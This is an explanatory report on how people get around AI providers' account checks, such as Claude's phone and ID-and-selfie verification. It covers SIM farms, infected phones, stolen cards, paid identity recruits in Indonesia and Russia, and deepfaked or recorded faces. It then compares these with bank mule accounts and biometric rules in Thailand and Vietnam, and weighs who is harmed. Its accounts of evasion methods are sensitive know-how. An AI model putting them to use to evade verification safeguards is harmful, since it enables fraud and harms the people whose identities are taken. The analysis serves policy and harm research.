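The numbers were registered to people from over 80 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol*. Europol didn't explain how the cards came to be registered in those people's names. One answer, from recent Indian police cases, is that the person selling a SIM card keeps a second one in the customer's name.

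SIM card buyers in India often prove their identity with biometric data such as a fingerprint. In Ahmedabad, police accuse a sales agent for several phone companies of using his customers' biometrics to activate extra cards in their names. *Ahmedabad Cyber Police bust 'Boss Scam' ring* (Singh, 2026) reports that he allegedly sold about 21,000 codes for shopping sites and games over five years, at roughly 100 rupees (a little over a dollar) each, and another 900 for opening WhatsApp accounts at about 250 rupees each. Investigators in Bhopal described a simpler trick to the Free Press Journal (*SIM Card Agents Under Scrutiny Over Link To Fraud Syndicates In Bhopal*, 2026). The agent tells the customer that the identity check has failed, asks them to repeat it, and uses the second set of data for a card the customer never sees.

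These are police allegations, and none of the codes were for AI accounts, but they show what can happen when a government tightens the rules for buying a SIM card. Requiring photo ID probably helps make codes expensive in Japan and Australia. In India the requirement hasn't stopped the trade, and it gives dishonest agents a reason to collect other people's fingerprints. Those people may then have to explain to the police why a SIM card in their name was used in a fraud.

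Victims of that fraud lose far more money than the farms earn. Police linked the 4,500 cards in the Ahmedabad case to 251 complaints from 26 Indian states, 194 of them about online financial fraud. In the case that started the investigation, a fraudster posing as a company executive persuaded an employee to transfer 15 million rupees, of which police recovered 13 million. The sales agent allegedly earned about 2.3 million rupees over five years. A month later, Mumbai police arrested three people and seized 669 SIM cards and 100 handsets. According to *Mumbai Cyber Crime* (Apraj, 2026), these had been used to supply WhatsApp accounts to overseas investment fraudsters. In the European case, investigators attributed about 1,700 frauds in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia to the farm's customers, with losses of €4.5 million, or around €1,400 per case. Other customers had used its accounts for extortion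 and migrant smuggling.

A person who buys one code for an AI account helps keep such a business going, but it is hard to say how much. The Cambridge index records prices and stock, which don't show how many codes people buy for each platform.

In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, according to the University of Cambridge. Sources disagree about whether the law took effect then. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) described the ban as already in force, with an exception for legitimate uses, but the University of Cambridge wrote in December 2025 that researchers could use the index to track the law's effects "once it is implemented". The Cambridge account is probably more reliable, since The Star was reporting on the Cambridge team's study.

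If the ban works, the price of a British code should rise from 10 cents. Farms elsewhere may sell more numbers from other countries. Something similar has happened in Russia, where a new law banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers, but some still operated from Russia and sold numbers from other countries.

### Infected phones and public numbers

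Some borrowed numbers have no victim, because certain websites publish phone numbers that anyone can use and display every text that arrives. Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code is 0000*, monitored 29 of these services for about a year and collected 70.95 million messages to 17,141 numbers. Nearly 80% of the messages contained a one-time code, a single-use link or both. Some of the users are surely fraudsters, while others just don't want to give a shopping site their real number, and the messages don't show which kind of user requested them. The websites rotate their numbers, so a later customer of the phone company may receive one that strangers have already used to open accounts.

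Other numbers come from phones whose owners don't know they are being used. *SMS PVA*, a 2022 report by Dong, Flores and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, traced one code-selling service to malicious software on thousands of Android phones. The software intercepts texts from particular websites, sends the codes to the seller and hides the messages from the owner. It ignores all other texts, which makes it harder to notice. The owner has already paid for the phone, the SIM card and the connection, so the seller can undercut any SIM farm. The seller can also offer numbers from countries such as Singapore, where strict ID rules make SIM farms difficult to run.

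Some owners had installed a malicious app, but others had bought a phone with the software already on it. Trend Micro examined one such phone for *Lemon Group’s Cybercriminal Businesses Built on Preinfected Devices* (2023) and found that somebody had tampered with its system files. The company detected more than 490,000 phone numbers that a single group had used to receive codes, and traced infected devices to over 180 countries. The group advertised that it reached 8.9 million devices, but no outsider has confirmed that number, and a seller has good reason to inflate it.

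The victims are disproportionately people with cheap phones. Dong and colleagues found that most of the affected models came from budget brands, and they counted the most infections in Indonesia (47,357), Russia (16,157) and Thailand (11,196). A separate campaign reached people through advertisements and 2,600 Telegram bots. According to SC Media's *Widespread Android SMS stealer campaign detailed*, it could capture codes for more than 600 services and left some victims with charges on their phone bills.

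Most owners of infected phones will never notice any harm. Dong and colleagues looked up the WhatsApp and Telegram accounts attached to a sample of these phones' numbers and found that most had two, one that appeared to be the owner's and another with a very different profile. But a cap on accounts per number could harm the owner. If an AI provider allows one account per number and a stranger has already used the owner's number, the owner can't open an account. If the provider then bans the stranger and blocks the number, the owner is blocked too. Dong and colleagues don't report a case of this. The closest case they describe is that of a Russian man whom a car-sharing company accused of being involved in an accident, after someone else had opened an account in his name and verified it with a disposable SIM card.

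Other people sell their codes knowingly. Thomas and colleagues found marketplaces where buyers offered around 20 cents per text and people with phones replied with the code. Many of the numbers in their data came from India and Indonesia, and the team suspected that these belonged to paid workers in the same places where people solved CAPTCHAs for a living. These sellers were at least paid, but they could hardly have known what the buyer would do with the account.

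### Stolen cards

Much less is known about the payment cards. Some belong to people who agreed to lend or rent them. Others are stolen, like those that Anthropic says Chinese AI laboratories used.

Some thieves steal card details by running fake online shops. Krebs on Security (2025) describes sites that appear in searches for a particular product, at a good price. The customer enters their card details, the fake shop asks for the one-time code that protects the payment, and the product never comes. Customers who pay with PayPal can lose control of their PayPal account. The fake shops last longer than ordinary phishing sites because the thieves don't have to send suspicious messages to attract victims, and people take far longer to report the sites.

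A cardholder who spots an unfamiliar charge can usually dispute it. The bank then takes the money back from the AI company, which has already used computing power on the thief's requests. Cardholders who don't notice the charge keep paying, and it can be easy to miss if they already subscribe to the same service.

Stolen cards also weaken the subscription fee, which is the measure that works best against farms in Maleki and colleagues' model. A farm can spread the price of a phone number across many accounts, but it has to pay a separate subscription fee for each one. With a stolen card, the cardholder or the AI company pays that fee instead. If a provider ends free trials and charges for every account from the first day, it makes farms that pay their own fees unprofitable and gives the others more reason to steal.

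## Whose faces and documents pass the live checks?

Someone can sell a phone verification code without meeting the buyer, and the owner of the number may never find out. A pass on Claude's document-and-selfie check is harder to supply because it requires a person whose face matches the document, or something that looks enough like that person, in front of the camera.

### Why a stricter check needs a real person

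The more a provider checks, the more an evader has to obtain. If the provider asks only for a picture of a document, a forged picture may be enough, and the name on it can be invented. If the provider also asks for a selfie, the face has to match the document, but a forger can put their own photograph on it. Anthropic requires the physical document, so the forger has to produce a convincing object instead of an image file. A liveness check, when it works, also rules out photographs and old recordings. Evaders who can't pass all of these checks need a genuine document and its owner in the same place.

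People still try forgery. Antipov writes that members of Chinese-language forums discuss services that make fake documents with AI, but complain about the quality and warn that the operators may be collecting customers' photos. A customer's photo could then end up in someone else's fake passport. Qian, however, writes that generated IDs and faces can get past the checks of major platforms. She describes recruiting real people as a more laborious method that remains if providers learn to recognise the fakes. Both could be right if some providers check more carefully than others.

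Evaders who need a face can pay someone to take the check, trick someone into taking it, reuse a recording, or generate a face with AI. Most of the news in autumn 2026 was about paying people to take the check.

### Paid recruits in Indonesia, Russia and Africa

In November 2026 a post went viral on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The poster claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to complete Claude's identity check in person. The poster also claimed to be reselling the accounts. Antipov, who takes the story from the Indonesian outlet Tirto, says nobody has independently confirmed a completed sale. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), an article on an Indonesian blog, noted on 9 November that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed similar claims made on X.

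The RedNote post is weak evidence because its author was selling accounts, and a long journey to find living account holders makes good advertising when buyers worry about bans. The route is also odd, since it crosses the whole of Java, where more than half of Indonesians live and a recruiter could presumably have found willing people.

A humorous essay on the Chinese news site iFeng, *被Claude封号逼疯的中国人，已经飞去非洲农村收账号了* (2026), has a more colourful version. In it, the seller goes door to door in Sumatra and has to teach the local women to use a smartphone before they can take the check. Other sellers fly to African villages without roads, where some of the people who verify may hardly ever have used an electronic device. But the essay opens with an invented scene in which a woman in Burundi who never went to school writes code with Claude at three in the morning. Its Sumatra passage probably retells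 the same RedNote post, so it doesn't corroborate it.

Advertisements are better evidence. According to Antipov, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found Claude accounts on sale in the names of people in Indonesia for 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $49 to $340), depending on the subscription plan. The sellers did not promise that the accounts would keep working. The listings show only that such accounts are offered for sale, not how many exist, whether the people named in them agreed, or whether any came from the motorcyclist.

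The method may be older than Claude's checks. Bhyllabus l'énigme recounts another story from X, about an Indonesian share-trading app that gave each new user shares worth 100,000 rupiah (about $6). People supposedly went to poor villages, signed up the residents, sold the shares and paid the residents in rice. Nobody has confirmed this either, and the blog warns that the two stories may be unrelated. In both, a company pays for new users and an intermediary collects the payment by supplying people who have no use for the product.

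Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reported on 25 November that intermediaries in Russia charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a customer's Claude account through the check. They find citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites and in other workplaces and offer them a "small reward" for using their documents. A day later, Antipov's *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (2026) explained that intermediaries choose these nationalities because Claude is available in all three countries but not in Russia.

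This scheme is flawed because a Tajik passport doesn't entitle a programmer in Moscow to use Claude while he is still in Russia. The customer has paid for an account that Anthropic can still close and that now has a stranger's identity attached to it. That might limit repeat business, though customers who have just lost an account after showing a Russian passport may think it worth the money.

Life.ru credits the story to Baza, a Russian Telegram channel, and Antipov's article adds no other source. The price and the workplaces are plausible, but both come from Baza alone. Neither article reports how many people have bought the service or what share of the fee goes to the workers.

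Qian had described something similar in May, about a month after Anthropic introduced the consumer checks. She wrote that agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will verify in person. Like much of her account, this claim rests on informal conversations and desk research, and she names no country, price or number of recruits. She knows the trade well, so the claim is some evidence of what sellers say they do.

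This evidence makes it fairly likely that some intermediaries pay people to pass Claude's check, but it isn't enough to estimate whether they have recruited dozens of people or many thousands.

### What a face costs

The best inside account of the business comes from cryptocurrency, where sellers have arranged identity checks for years. For *$20 for a face*, a Foresight News investigation, angelilu (2026) interviewed a seller with five years in the trade. He contacts what he calls a "qualified foreigner", who completes the check after some training. The seller then hands the account to the buyer. The people who complete the checks live mostly in South-East Asia, East Africa and Latin America and think of this as part-time online work. angelilu puts their pay at a few dollars to a few tens of dollars per check. The seller wouldn't give his own rate, but a recruiting advertisement on a Russian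 forum offered 1,500 to 2,000 roubles per video check, with several checks a day.

World, formerly Worldcoin, uses a stricter test than Claude's. It scans people's irises with a purpose-built device and gives each person one digital ID, which is supposed to show that its holder is a unique human. Qian and angelilu both report a black market supplied from Cambodia and Kenya at under $30, but Qian says the goods are iris scans and angelilu says they are World IDs. IDs seem more likely, since a buyer can use an ID but has little use for a scan. If so, the device may have correctly confirmed that each seller was a unique person, who then sold the ID. According to angelilu, Thai authorities ordered the deletion of 1.2 million sets of iris data. Deletion may protect people against a leak, but it doesn't return an ID they have already sold.

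The table puts these prices together, with dollar figures at approximately the exchange rates of 2026.

| What is for sale | Buyer pays | Identity holder gets | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details, document images and a video selfie, early 2025 | $12 | Unknown | Persona |
| A World ID | Under $30 | Unknown | angelilu |
| A passed Claude check in Russia | $45 to $57 | A "small reward" | Life.ru |
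| A Claude account in an Indonesian's name | $49 to $340 | Unknown | Antipov |
| A video check advertised on a Russian forum | Unknown | $17 to $23 | angelilu |

If the building workers earned the forum rate, they would keep 30 to 50% of what the customer pays, but that is only a guess because the forum advertisement came from a different trade. A recorded package costs $12, while a person who turns up costs about $50. Buyers seem willing to pay several times more for somebody who can respond to the camera, as one would expect if liveness checks stop most recordings. But the two prices are well over a year apart and come from different markets.

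Phone codes can be cheap even in a rich country such as Britain, where SIM cards are easy to buy. But the crypto seller told angelilu that faces cost more in richer regions, and that people refuse if the fee won't buy them breakfast. American identities are the hardest to supply. An evader who can use a document from any supported country will therefore look for one where people are poorest. A provider that replaces a phone check with a face check shifts the work of supplying credentials from SIM farms to poor people.

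At about $50 per verified identity, collecting free credits would be pointless if the document checks covered the API accounts that receive them. Resellers who split a subscription can afford that price more easily. For a reseller with Anthropic's $200 monthly plan, the identity adds 25% to costs if the account lasts one month and about 4% if it lasts six. If Anthropic closes the account after a week, the reseller loses roughly $150 of unused subscription as well as the $50. Quick bans therefore hurt this kind of reseller more than the price of an identity does.

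Live checks also require more people. If every account in the network of more than 20,000 that Anthropic described in February had needed its own verified person, the operators would have had to find more than 20,000 people and pay them about $1 million at the Russian price. They might have had the money, but recruiting that many people one village at a time would be slow, which counts in favour of the check.

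### Recordings and generated faces

An identity farm collects real people's documents and faces, by payment, deception or theft, to pass checks for others. iProov (2024), a British company that sells biometric checks, announced in December 2024 that it had found one on the dark web. The group operated in Latin America and had collected many genuine identity documents with matching facial images. Checks for forgery can't catch these because they are real. iProov notified police in Latin America and also saw similar patterns in Eastern Europe, but did not confirm a link.

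iProov writes that the identities "may have been" obtained through payment, though its chief scientific officer, Andrew Newell, then speaks of people "willingly compromising their identities for short-term financial gain". The announcement gives no evidence of payment, and it doesn't give a price or the size of the collection. News reports have tended to treat this group as proof that people sell their identities, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Biometric Data Farming Operation Uncovered* repeats the claim with iProov's caution. It is credible that the collection exists, but the claim that its subjects were willing is a guess. The announcement also predates Claude's checks by more than a year.

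Persona (2026), the company that runs Claude's check, has published the largest count of fraud attempts. It analysed just over 27 million selfies that its systems rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, for customers in many industries. In 86.2% of cases, the attacker showed the camera something other than a live face, such as a printed photograph, a mask or another screen. In the rest, the attacker replaced the camera's picture with a prepared one. About 76.5% of all attempts involved no AI-generated content.

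The smaller group of attackers, who replaced the camera's picture, used videos of real people about 2.8 million times and AI-generated or altered faces 952,000 times. Persona describes this as "over three times" as often, although its own figures give 2.9. Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, says many of the videos come from people who were tricked into sharing a selfie or who took money without fully understanding what was happening. Persona doesn't say how it knows this or what share of the videos came from these people.

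Persona, which sells these checks, also suggests that attackers may choose real videos to avoid systems that look for AI-generated faces. If that is right, every improvement in detecting generated faces makes recordings of real people more valuable to attackers. The physical document requirement causes the same shift.

Persona's figure of 27 million counts each rejected attempt, so a fraud ring that submits hundreds of thousands of selfies counts hundreds of thousands of times. Persona treats all of these rejections as fraud, although its customers choose how strict the test is and a selfie that fails at one company might pass at another. Most importantly, the figure covers only failures, so it can't show whose faces pass. It leaves out both a woman in Sumatra who passes a genuine check by holding up her own identity card and turning her head when prompted, and a generated face that was good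 enough to get through.

Other sellers of verification have the same blind spot, but their figures for generated faces are close to Persona's 23.5%. Entrust (2025) linked deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images of people) to one in five biometric fraud attempts and reported that deepfaked selfies rose by 58% in 2025. The method used depends on the check. According to earlier Entrust figures cited by Infosecurity Magazine, deepfakes made up 24% of fraudulent attempts at checks that ask the user to move, but only 5% at basic selfie checks, where a photograph was often enough.

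Deepfake fraud sometimes uses a real person's face. ASIS International (2026) reports the verification company Shufti's breakdown of the deepfake fraud it tracked in 2025. Wholly synthetic faces of people who don't exist made up 42.3%. Another 17.6% were face swaps, which put a victim's face on the attacker's head, and 28.1% were manipulated live video, which could show either a real face or an invented one. Synthetic documents accounted for the rest. An invented person can't be blamed or left with a stranger's debt, so wholly synthetic faces are the least harmful kind of fake for the public, though not for the provider.

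A face that has passed one check can be reused in others. *From ‘Selfies to Signals’* (2026), which summarises data from the African verification company Smile ID, says that attackers reuse verified biometrics, take over accounts and move money between platforms. In its data, which came from over 200 million checks in 2025, fraud attempts at later stages, such as login and account recovery, outnumbered attempts at sign-up by more than five to one. These findings don't concern AI accounts in particular, but they show why a criminal might keep a recording after the first sale.

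### What the identity holder risks

The identity holder gets paid, and $20 for ten minutes in front of a phone is good money for a building worker or a farmer in a poor village. If nothing else happens, both sides may be happy with the deal.

Bhyllabus l'énigme points out that if the recruiter sets up the email address, password and recovery number, the identity holder loses control of the account on the first day. She can't see what the account is doing, close it, or stop the recruiter from selling it again. The blog advises people who have already signed up to change the password and restore their own recovery details. That is sensible, but a villager who never had the password can't do it.

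She may also get the blame. If a buyer used the account to plan a cyberattack, an investigator checking who had verified it would find her document and face on file, but probably not the recruiter's name. According to Antipov, Anthropic's consumer terms forbid sharing an account and make its owner responsible for whatever happens under it. The police might well work out that a farmer with no computer didn't write the malicious code, but she would have to deal with them first. Even a short investigation could harm a migrant worker in Russia, whose right to stay may depend on avoiding trouble with the authorities.

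OpenAI allows one verification per person, so a worker who has lent out their ID can't later verify an account of their own. A ban can have the same effect. The buyer can pay someone else to pass the check, but the worker may find years later that they can't use a service they need for their job.

The other risks depend on what the recruiter keeps. When somebody takes the check on Persona's own screens, the images go to Persona and the recruiter doesn't automatically receive a copy. But the recruiter usually supplies the phone, and can photograph the document and film the person's face before or after the check. The recruiter then has the kind of package that sold for $12 in early 2025. Qian warns that buyers can use such material to open fraudulent bank accounts, fabricate employment records or make deepfakes. The person can replace a phone number, card or passport, but can't replace their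 face.

Qian, Antipov and Bhyllabus l'énigme document no case of this involving a face collected for an AI account. iProov describes the farm's purpose but names no victim. The nearest examples come from other industries. For instance, according to angelilu, CoinDesk found four people linked to crypto-exchange accounts they knew nothing about. Even in these examples, the harm was the accounts themselves, and nobody traced where the identity data had come from.

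The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. Claude's consumer checks are only months old, and a person may not discover a loan in their name until a debt collector calls or a bank turns them down. They would then be unlikely to connect the loan with the ten minutes they spent in front of a stranger's phone. If a recruiter sold the same recording to several buyers, a court would struggle to determine which sale caused the loss. Criminals were selling stolen identities long before AI companies began checking identity, so they would have obtained the details of some of the people recruited for Claude anyway.

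### Does payment amount to consent?

Two companies that sell verification describe the people in this trade differently. Newell, at iProov, says they act willingly, while Tang, at Persona, says some get paid without fully understanding what is happening. Neither company publishes interviews with these people, and nobody else seems to have asked them systematically.

There is a decent argument for treating the payment as real consent. Adults often sell their labour on bad terms, and an outsider who declares that a poor person can't have meant yes is being condescending. Bhyllabus l'énigme similarly warns against calling the villagers stupid, since cash today can reasonably seem more real than a digital risk nobody has explained. The Central Asian building worker probably does understand the main point of his bargain, which is that his passport and the check are meant to make someone else's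 account look like his.

The worker has agreed to help a stranger pass a check today, and his payment covers that at most. But unless somebody told him, he has not agreed to let Persona store his passport images, to have his name attached to whatever the stranger does next, or to have his photograph resold.

The woman in Sumatra, if she exists, agreed only to have her picture taken for money. Someone who needed a lesson in using a smartphone that morning is unlikely to know what an online account is, why it is worth money in China, or what a company in San Francisco might do with a picture of her face. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who the user is, but that reassurance is for people who intend to use Claude, and here the recruiter is holding the phone and explaining the screen. A "harvested face" is a facial image or video of a real person that passes a check the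 person did not knowingly agree to. Hers would qualify even though she was paid.

The smartphone lesson comes from a comic essay, so it can't carry much weight as a fact. The general problem doesn't depend on it. Bhyllabus l'énigme lists warning signs for people approached by a recruiter, and they work fairly well as a test of consent:

- The recruiter brings the device, creates the email address or keeps the password.
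- The recruiter asks for one-time codes, or wants the participant to hand over their phone afterwards.
- The recruiter discourages people from reading the terms, or hurries them.
- Payment comes only once the account is active.

Most of these are hard to avoid in a trade that exists to hand accounts to other people. The recruiter has to end up with the password, and the buyer has to be able to lock the identity holder out, since otherwise she could take the account back. The crypto seller warns his own customers of this risk, telling them not to leave large sums in an account registered with another person's information. Once she is locked out, the identity holder can't withdraw her consent.

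Repeat checks give the identity holder a little power back, because she could refuse or ask for more money when a provider asks for her face again. In practice, the recruiter has probably left the village by then, and the buyer loses the account. The crypto seller told angelilu that he can't supply accounts that require a face scan at every login, because the foreigners can't keep flying to China. Buyers may respond by preferring people they can reach again, such as workers on a nearby building site, or by asking recruiters for a recording good enough to reuse. A recording would leave the identity holder worse off than a single live check, because the buyer would no longer need her permission for later checks.

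## What happened when banks and crypto exchanges tightened their checks?

Banks have checked their customers' identities for much longer than AI companies have, and criminals have had just as long to find people who will pass the checks for them. Finance is therefore the best place to look for the effects of stricter checks, though the comparison is imperfect. People who lose money to fraud usually tell their bank eventually, and the bank can see where the money went, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to report a borrowed Claude account.

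### How a mule account works

Suppose a fraudster persuades someone in Britain to pay for a car that doesn't exist. The police could soon identify the fraudster if the payment went to the fraudster's own account, so it goes to a money mule, someone who lets criminals use their account. The money is moved on before the buyer suspects anything.

Westmore and Owen (2025), in *Following the Fraud*, examined £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in 2024. About 28% of the money paid into these accounts was gone within 15 minutes, and another 25% within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day. Just over half of the payments out were instant bank transfers, and much of the rest was card spending and cash withdrawals.

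About 60% of the mule accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. Most of the holders had probably opened them as ordinary customers and lent them out later, so a stricter check at sign-up would not have caught these people. Westmore and Owen think criminals prefer established accounts, where a new payment looks less out of place.

Their data come from one large traditional bank, which also paid for the research. Digital banks and payment firms may have more accounts opened for the purpose. Westmore and Owen found that newer firms received a disproportionate share of the money mules sent on, and one firm received 20% of the instant transfers by value. They suspect criminals look for weaker controls, so a check at one bank would partly move the problem to another.

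Targeting mule accounts may still be the best way to fight fraud. In a white paper for We Fight Fraud, a British anti-fraud group, Kingston, Cooper and colleagues quote a 2010 argument by Florêncio and Herley that thieves could break into plenty of bank accounts but had too few untraceable ways to get the money out, so a small fall in break-ins would not reduce successful thefts, but a fall in the number of mules would. AI resellers are in much the same position, since they have nothing to sell without accounts.

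### Who lends an account

Most known mules in Britain are young, and many are poor, but their age profile varies by source. Cifas, a service through which British firms share fraud reports, published its latest figures in *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Cardiff University's *Most money laundering arrests involve people under the age of 30* (2026) uses arrest figures that academics collected from 36 police forces. Kingston and colleagues used records of known mules that the credit-reference agency Experian had matched to its own data.

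| Source | What it counts | Number | Share who were young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifas | UK muling cases, first half of 2026 | Over 13,000 | 57% under 30, including 17% under 21 |
| Kingston and colleagues | UK mule accounts over six years | 72,000 | 37.5% under 29 |
| Cardiff University | Money-laundering arrests, England and Wales, 2020 to 2025 | 14,493 | 62% adults under 30 |

None of these is a representative sample of mules. The arrests cover all money laundering, including laundering by professionals. Cifas depends on what firms report to it, and many firms report little. According to the FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, 25 firms dropped 194,084 mules as customers between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37% of them to Cifas' database. Cifas' count also rose by 69% in a year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK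 Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) attributes some of that rise to better detection and a new reporting category.

The income figures come only from Experian. In its data, almost two-thirds of mules earned less than £22,000 a year, and mules were most common in the most deprived parts of England. More than half had poor or very poor credit ratings, but these are current ratings, so muling may have caused some of the bad credit. Criminals paid mules between £25 and £250 per transaction, if they paid at all.

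Recruiters are often people the mule already knows. In a survey for the British Home Office, reported in *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), 80% of muling took place at the request of someone the mule knew, either in person or online. Many thought they were doing a favour. The survey included only people who had said they would be willing to move money in an imagined scenario, and 99 of the 208 respondents had acted as mules. *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime*, a study of 15 Dutch police investigations, found that criminals approached mules and other helpers in person as well as on Telegram and Snapchat.

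Trust makes it hard to judge whether money mules consent, much as poverty does for people who sell the use of their face to verify a Claude account. One of Kingston and colleagues' six interviewees started at 15, and recalled that people like him would hand over their bank card and PIN without much persuasion. In a mock recruitment exercise, 20 of 30 students submitted their details. After watching a film about muling, only two did. The film clearly had an effect, although students who had just watched it could probably guess that the next suspicious offer was an attempt to recruit mules.

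Police find many more mules than recruiters. Investigators in Europol's 2023 operation identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for each recruiter, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. The true ratio may well be high, since a recruiter can use many mules. But the account is in the mule's name, not the recruiter's, and this alone would skew the count towards mules. Samantha Mapston, one of the academics behind the Cardiff figures, says the justice system in England and Wales handles simple cases better than complex ones. Courts there convicted 108 children and 420 people aged 18 to 24 of money laundering over the period of the arrests.

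### Thailand's face scans

In March 2023 Thailand's central bank announced that customers would soon have to scan their faces to make large transfers in a banking app. Bangkok Post's *Banks tell users* (2023) gave the thresholds as 50,000 baht (about $1,450) for one transfer and 200,000 baht for a day's total. The 50,000-baht threshold affected about 1% of daily mobile transactions, according to The Nation's *How strong is Biometric Scan in the fight against Financial Frauds?* (2023).

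Banks began enforcing the rule by July. In early October, the security company Group-IB found the earliest traces of GoldPickaxe, malware that collects face scans. According to Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC*, it posed as a Thai government app, such as one for pensions, and asked users to scan their faces and photograph their identity cards. It could also intercept text messages. The criminals could then use face-swapping software to pass a bank's check as the victim.

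Group-IB attributes GoldPickaxe to a Chinese-speaking gang that was already writing banking malware aimed at Vietnam. The gang would probably have attacked Thai customers even without the face-scan rule, so the rule didn't cause all of the losses. But it probably did give the gang a reason to collect faces, which victims can't change as they would a password.

It is unclear how many people lost money to GoldPickaxe. Group-IB, which sells protection against such software, saw no thefts that used the stolen face scans, but the Thai police confirmed that criminals were using captured scans to get into victims' accounts. In February 2024 a person in Vietnam lost more than $40,000 after scanning their face for a malicious app. Group-IB suspects GoldPickaxe was involved but has no direct evidence.

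Thai fraud figures strongly support the rule's defenders. Thais call software that takes over a phone and empties its owner's bank account a "money-sucking app". The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025) reports that the central bank counted 7,444 cases of this fraud in 2023 and none from the start of 2025 to that September. The drop to zero also suggests that GoldPickaxe did not keep this kind of theft going for long, unless banks recorded thefts with stolen faces under another name.

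The face scan can't be credited with all of the reduction in fraud, because it was one of several new requirements. Thai News Agency's *BoT Issues New Measures to Prevent Online Fraud* reports that banks also had to stop sending customers links by text or email, limit each user to one device, and notify customers before each transaction. Tilleke & Gibbins (2026), a law firm, credits security standards from 2024 with a significant reduction in the same fraud. The central bank evidently still supports the scans, because a draft it published in July 2026 would extend biometric checks to internet banking and phase out texted codes for approving transactions.

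A thief using a money-sucking app has to pass as the customer, which a face scan is meant to prevent. Face scans do much less against scams in which the customer makes the payment, because someone who believes they are investing in a real company will scan their own face. Thais lost nearly 98 billion baht (about $3 billion) to digital scams in one year, and more than a million people have reported online fraud to the police since 2022.

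### When the freezes reached shopkeepers

To stop these scams, the Thai authorities went after the accounts that received the money. By September 2025 the central bank had dealt with over 2.8 million mule accounts, which it said had helped reduce losses by 3.3 billion baht. That is only about 3% of the 98 billion baht lost in a year. Part of the difficulty is that victims take more than 18 hours on average to realise they have lost their money, while scammers move it on in three minutes.

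The Thai authorities therefore began to trace the money and freeze the accounts that mules had paid. In September 2025 banks flagged an average of 10,000 accounts a week, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025), and the central bank admitted that some belonged to legitimate customers. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reported that thousands of innocent people were affected. It described long queues at cash machines and complaints from shop owners, street vendors and workers who had lost access to their money without warning.

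Some people whose accounts were frozen had sold something to a criminal. In The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), senior cybercrime officer Trairong Phiwpan said that criminals who once relied on mule accounts were increasingly buying goods from unsuspecting online sellers and reselling them for cash. A shop that sends a fridge to such a customer has done nothing wrong, but its bank sees a large payment from a suspicious source and freezes the account. Trairong added that some sellers had knowingly staged fake sales for a commission, so the banks could not believe everyone who complained.

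This is an unusually clear case of displaced harm. When mule accounts became harder to use, criminals turned to people who knew even less about what they were involved in, and the banks' next measure harmed those people. A mule has at least lent out an account, usually for money or as a favour, while the shopkeeper had only received an ordinary order.

The harm to most innocent customers was probably brief. According to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025), banks promised to release these customers' money within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days. They also promised to hold only the suspicious sum instead of the whole account. Cash withdrawals rose sharply in September because people feared freezes, but Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports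 that payments were back to normal by October. A market trader who lives on each day's takings might still struggle after three days without money.

Thai officials say that scammers are also persuading more young people to open accounts, and the central bank responded with daily limits of 3,000 to 10,000 baht for customers aged 12 to 18. Thairath's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026) reports that banks were due to have the limits in place by October 2026. A natural explanation would be that scammers turned to children because adults' accounts had become harder to get, but the officials don't say whether that was the reason.

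### Vietnam's fall in fraud

Vietnam's rule covers much smaller payments than Thailand's. Since 1 July 2024, customers have needed a biometric check to transfer more than 10 million dong (about $400) at once or 20 million in a day. By late September, banks had collected and verified biometric data for about 38 million accounts.

The State Bank of Vietnam reported the first results of biometric authentication in Doanh Nghiep Hoi Nhap's *Significant drop in fraud cases following nearly three months of biometric authentication* (2024). In August 2024, banks recorded 700 cases of customers losing money to fraud, about half the monthly average for January to July. The number of accounts that received the stolen money fell by about 72%, to 682. Electronic payments held steady at over 25 million transactions a day.

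The January-to-July average includes July, when the rule was already in force, so the real fall may have been slightly larger. But one month is a short test, and a newly announced crackdown can scare criminals off for a while. The bigger problem is that 700 cases a month can hardly be all the bank fraud in a country of about 100 million people. The figures come from the banks, which probably hear more about thefts from accounts than about customers who were talked into paying. If so, the fall is largely in the kind of fraud that biometric checks are best at stopping.

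Later figures are mixed. The Investor's *Nationwide banking data 'cleanup' boosts digital payment security* reports that fraud cases were 59% below their level before July 2024, a larger drop than the one recorded in August 2024. Accounts receiving illicit funds were down 52%, a smaller drop than in August. If the August and later comparisons used a similar starting point, the number of these accounts had risen from 28% of the old level to 48%, so criminals had recovered part of their supply.

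Vietnam's biometric rule at first covered only personal accounts, and fraudsters exploited the gap. Within three months, a police colonel, Hoang Ngoc Bach, warned that they had begun setting up shell companies and asking victims to pay into the company accounts. According to SGGP's *SBV intensifies fight against online banking fraud via biometric verification*, some used forged identity cards, while others hired people to set up the companies or bought existing accounts through social media groups. Vietnam closed the gap on 1 July 2025 by requiring a biometric check of each company's legal representative.

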